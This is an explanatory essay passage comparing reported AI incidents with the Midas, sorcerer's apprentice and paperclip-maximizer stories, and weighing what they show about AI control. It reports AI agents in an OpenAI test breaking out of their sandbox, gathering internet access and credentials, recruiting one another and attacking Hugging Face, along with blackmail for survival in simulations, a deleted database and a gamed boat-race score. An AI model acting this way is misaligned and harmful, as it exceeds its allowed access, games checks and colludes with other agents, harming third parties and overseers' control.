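Newspapers preferred the sorcerer's apprentice. In *The AI Pandora's Box is open*, a columnist for South Africa's Sunday Times recalls being frightened as a child by Mickey Mouse's multiplying buckets and says that the mops and buckets "got away from" OpenAI and Anthropic. The columnist also mentions genies, Pandora and the paperclips. *Cómo el poema de la escoba obediente de Goethe de 1797* (Florez, 2026), in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, credits Goethe's poem about an obedient broom with predicting today's difficulty in controlling AI.

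The multiplying brooms resemble hundreds of agents joining an attack within hours, but Goethe's brooms don't talk to one another or divide up the work. His apprentice also can't stop them because he has forgotten the magic word, whereas OpenAI could have ended its test at any time but wasn't watching it.

### How closely the incidents match the stories

The table compares the five cases with the three stories.

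| Case | Was the goal wrong? | Was a measure gamed? | Did the system seek resources? | Could people stop it? | How large was the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Yes, points stood in for finishing | Yes | No | Yes, at once | None |
| Blackmail tests | It conflicted with the company's new aims | No | No, only its own survival | Yes, in a simulation | None, as Kyle was fictional |
| Deleted database | No sign of it | No sign of it | No sign of it | Nobody did in time | One company's database and backups |
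| Gym booking | It left out other people | No | Only a place in the class | Nobody did in time | Other people's reservations |
| Hugging Face | Some tasks were impossible | The agents tried to | Yes: internet access, credentials and control of computers | Yes, but OpenAI noticed too late | A break-in at one company |
| King Midas | Yes, it left out food | Yes, in effect | No | Yes, in Ovid | A king's misery, or his death |
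| Sorcerer's apprentice | It had no stopping point | Yes, in effect | Water | Only the master could | A flooded house |
| Paperclip maximizer | Yes | In some versions | Everything | No | Everyone |

The boat is the purest case of a gamed measure, and it closely matches the Midas story. The Hugging Face incident is the only one that has much in common with the paperclip maximizer. The agents were not instructed to get internet access or collect other people's credentials. They did both because it helped them achieve another goal, as instrumental convergence predicts.

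In other ways the agents were unlike the paperclip machine. Those that risked their own runs to benefit the group were not each maximizing a private score. Agents were easier to persuade when they had little to lose, and recruiters chose ones that had almost used up their budgets or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. The agents also did not resist stopping. On 12 July a large number of runs stopped together, for reasons METR could not discover, and the attack dwindled.

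It is also unclear whether outer or inner misalignment caused the incident. If training rewarded agents for getting past scorers, their behaviour at Hugging Face followed from a badly chosen reward, which is outer misalignment. The fault was inner misalignment if training rewarded honest work but the agents learned a goal nobody chose, which was to get a passing mark by any means. OpenAI says it trained the research model during weeks when agents already had an unintended message board and internet access, which suggests that training may have encouraged agents to use both. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose.

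### Rogue agents, missing limits and faulty brakes

Many news reports said that the agents had "gone rogue". Deven Desai, a professor of business law and ethics at the Georgia Institute of Technology, objected to the phrase in an essay that Mapping Ignorance published. He wrote that only humans go rogue and that the word suggests the companies could not control the agents. He prefers the term "WarGames problem", after the 1983 film. In the film, as Homeland Security News Wire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem* retells it, a teenager hacks into a computer to play a game about nuclear war, unaware that the machine can launch America's missiles. He switches off his own computer, but the one he hacked keeps trying to win.

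Desai argues that software will try every available way to reach its goal unless someone specifies what it may not do, and that computer scientists have known this for decades. He treats the incident as negligence and implies that companies should be held to limits they already knew how to set.

The evidence for negligence is considerable. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. OpenAI's report describes agents exchanging notes in May, some of which reached the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July the company took the compromised service offline, and two days later it resumed testing. It didn't detect suspicious activity until 19 July, six days after the attack ended. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight,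 some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Desai's explanation of the agents' behaviour fits less well. OpenAI had set a limit by trying to seal off the sandbox, and the agents' reasoning shows that they knew they had gone beyond the task. But the sandbox had holes, and the agents crossed the limit even though they knew about it. Specifying more limits would help only if training also made agents respect them.

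An essay in Social Europe blames the way companies train their models. Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards narrow measures such as user approval, completed tasks and benchmark scores, producing what the essay calls "distorted intelligence". The essay compares this to a car with an impressive engine whose steering and brakes don't work, whereas most people, it says, picture a supercar with a mind of its own that wants to take the wheel from an inferior driver. It quotes one agent's reasoning during the attack: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

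The essay suggests using measures that are simpler and harder to game, and separate models for particular kinds of work. A model that does only legal work would have fewer ways to cause trouble elsewhere. The writer suspects that current AI is brittle and will malfunction more as people demand more of it. The Hugging Face attack fits this theory poorly, because agents organised themselves in large numbers and, as METR noted, reached results that even long-running single agents of similar ability probably could not have reached.

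A car with a powerful engine and no brakes is close to what people who tell the paperclip story have in mind, since their machine doesn't think itself superior to people either. The essay disagrees with them about whether AI will become much more powerful and, if it does, whether better training and monitoring would be enough.

The attack is therefore becoming a landmark narrative. Schneier and Raghavan use it to illustrate careless wishing, Desai to illustrate corporate negligence, and Social Europe to illustrate bad measures. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

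### Records and rates

The attack on Hugging Face makes a poor atrocity tale, partly because its victim is a company. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as strongly believing that OpenAI had no malicious intent. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets.

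Unlike a story about AI, the attack left a record that can be examined. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to the police before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI and METR then published separate accounts, and METR's corrected the common belief about the motive. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators should establish after such an incident which models took part, which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour.

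Investigators can also calculate what share of the agents joined the attack, but the result depends on which agents they include. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board joined, or 58 percent. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90 percent joined, which is the best guide to what agents did once they were among others planning an attack. But OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. If that means at least 20,000, no more than 3.5 percent took part, which is the best guide to how common attacking was in the whole test.

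Desai also cites a report that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents involving their agents. Most of these could be closer to the gym booking than to the Hugging Face attack, but a reader who has just heard about the attack may imagine tens of thousands like it, just as Americans in the 1980s imagined that strangers had taken most missing children.

None of this is evidence that AI will cause human extinction. The attack gives some support to one of the paperclip argument's four premises, that agents with modest goals will seek resources, and a little to another, that training can leave agents with goals their makers didn't intend. It gives almost none to the premise that a system could gain decisive power before anyone corrected it, because the agents controlled part of one company's systems for about two days before Hugging Face shut them out.

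That fairly harmless ending is not strong evidence of safety either. The agents were trying to pass a test, which did not require the planet's resources. METR's scope did not include whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, so this single incident can't settle how far such agents would go.

How much the attack should change somebody's mind depends on how surprising it would have been if AI were not a threat to humanity. Suppose a reader gives a 10 percent chance to the view that AI will eventually escape human control. She thinks an incident like this had a 90 percent chance of happening by now if that view is right, and a 60 percent chance if AI is merely a badly built product, as the Social Europe essay suggests. Her new estimate should be

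(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14.

Both views lead us to expect something like this attack, so it is only weak evidence for one over the other. It is much stronger evidence against the view that agents would never break out of a test.

### Waiting for an "AI Chernobyl"

Some people expect that only a far worse incident will persuade governments to act. Stuart Russell told the historian Nils Gilman in a 2026 podcast interview that the head of one AI company, whom he wouldn't name, did not expect government to step in before a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* reports that the executive considered intervention after such a disaster the best case. The alternative was that government would stay out until something larger and irreversible happened.

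Russell suggested that such a disaster might be a cyberattack or a disease engineered with AI. A cyberattack could take down a national power grid or freeze a country's financial system for weeks, and people would die because hospitals couldn't function and medicine wasn't delivered. He put the toll of Chernobyl at about 4,000 lives and a trillion dollars, and that of COVID at 20 million lives and 16 trillion dollars. COVID was 5,000 times as deadly but only 16 times as expensive, so "Chernobyl-scale" covers a wide range of disasters.

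Gilman concluded that the industry's leaders had accepted that they needed a catastrophe. One unnamed executive's remark, which reached readers through two other people, is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Commenters on his article doubted the scenario itself. One wrote that anyone who thinks a cyberattack could take down a power grid doesn't know much about security, and called the alarm over Anthropic's models a marketing stunt.

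An AI Chernobyl would give campaigners the victims and grieving families that the paperclip story lacks. It would also determine what people took the problem to be. The name already suggests an industrial accident, and therefore the need for a regulator with inspectors. Russell said that the White House had begun to discuss rules for AI like those of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before companies may sell them. If the disaster were a blackout, voters might demand better protection for power grids and take little interest in how training shapes an AI system's goals, much as the murder of Adam Walsh led to advice about strangers that didn't help runaways. The executive's hope also depends on a survivable disaster happening before an unsurvivable one, which he could not ensure.
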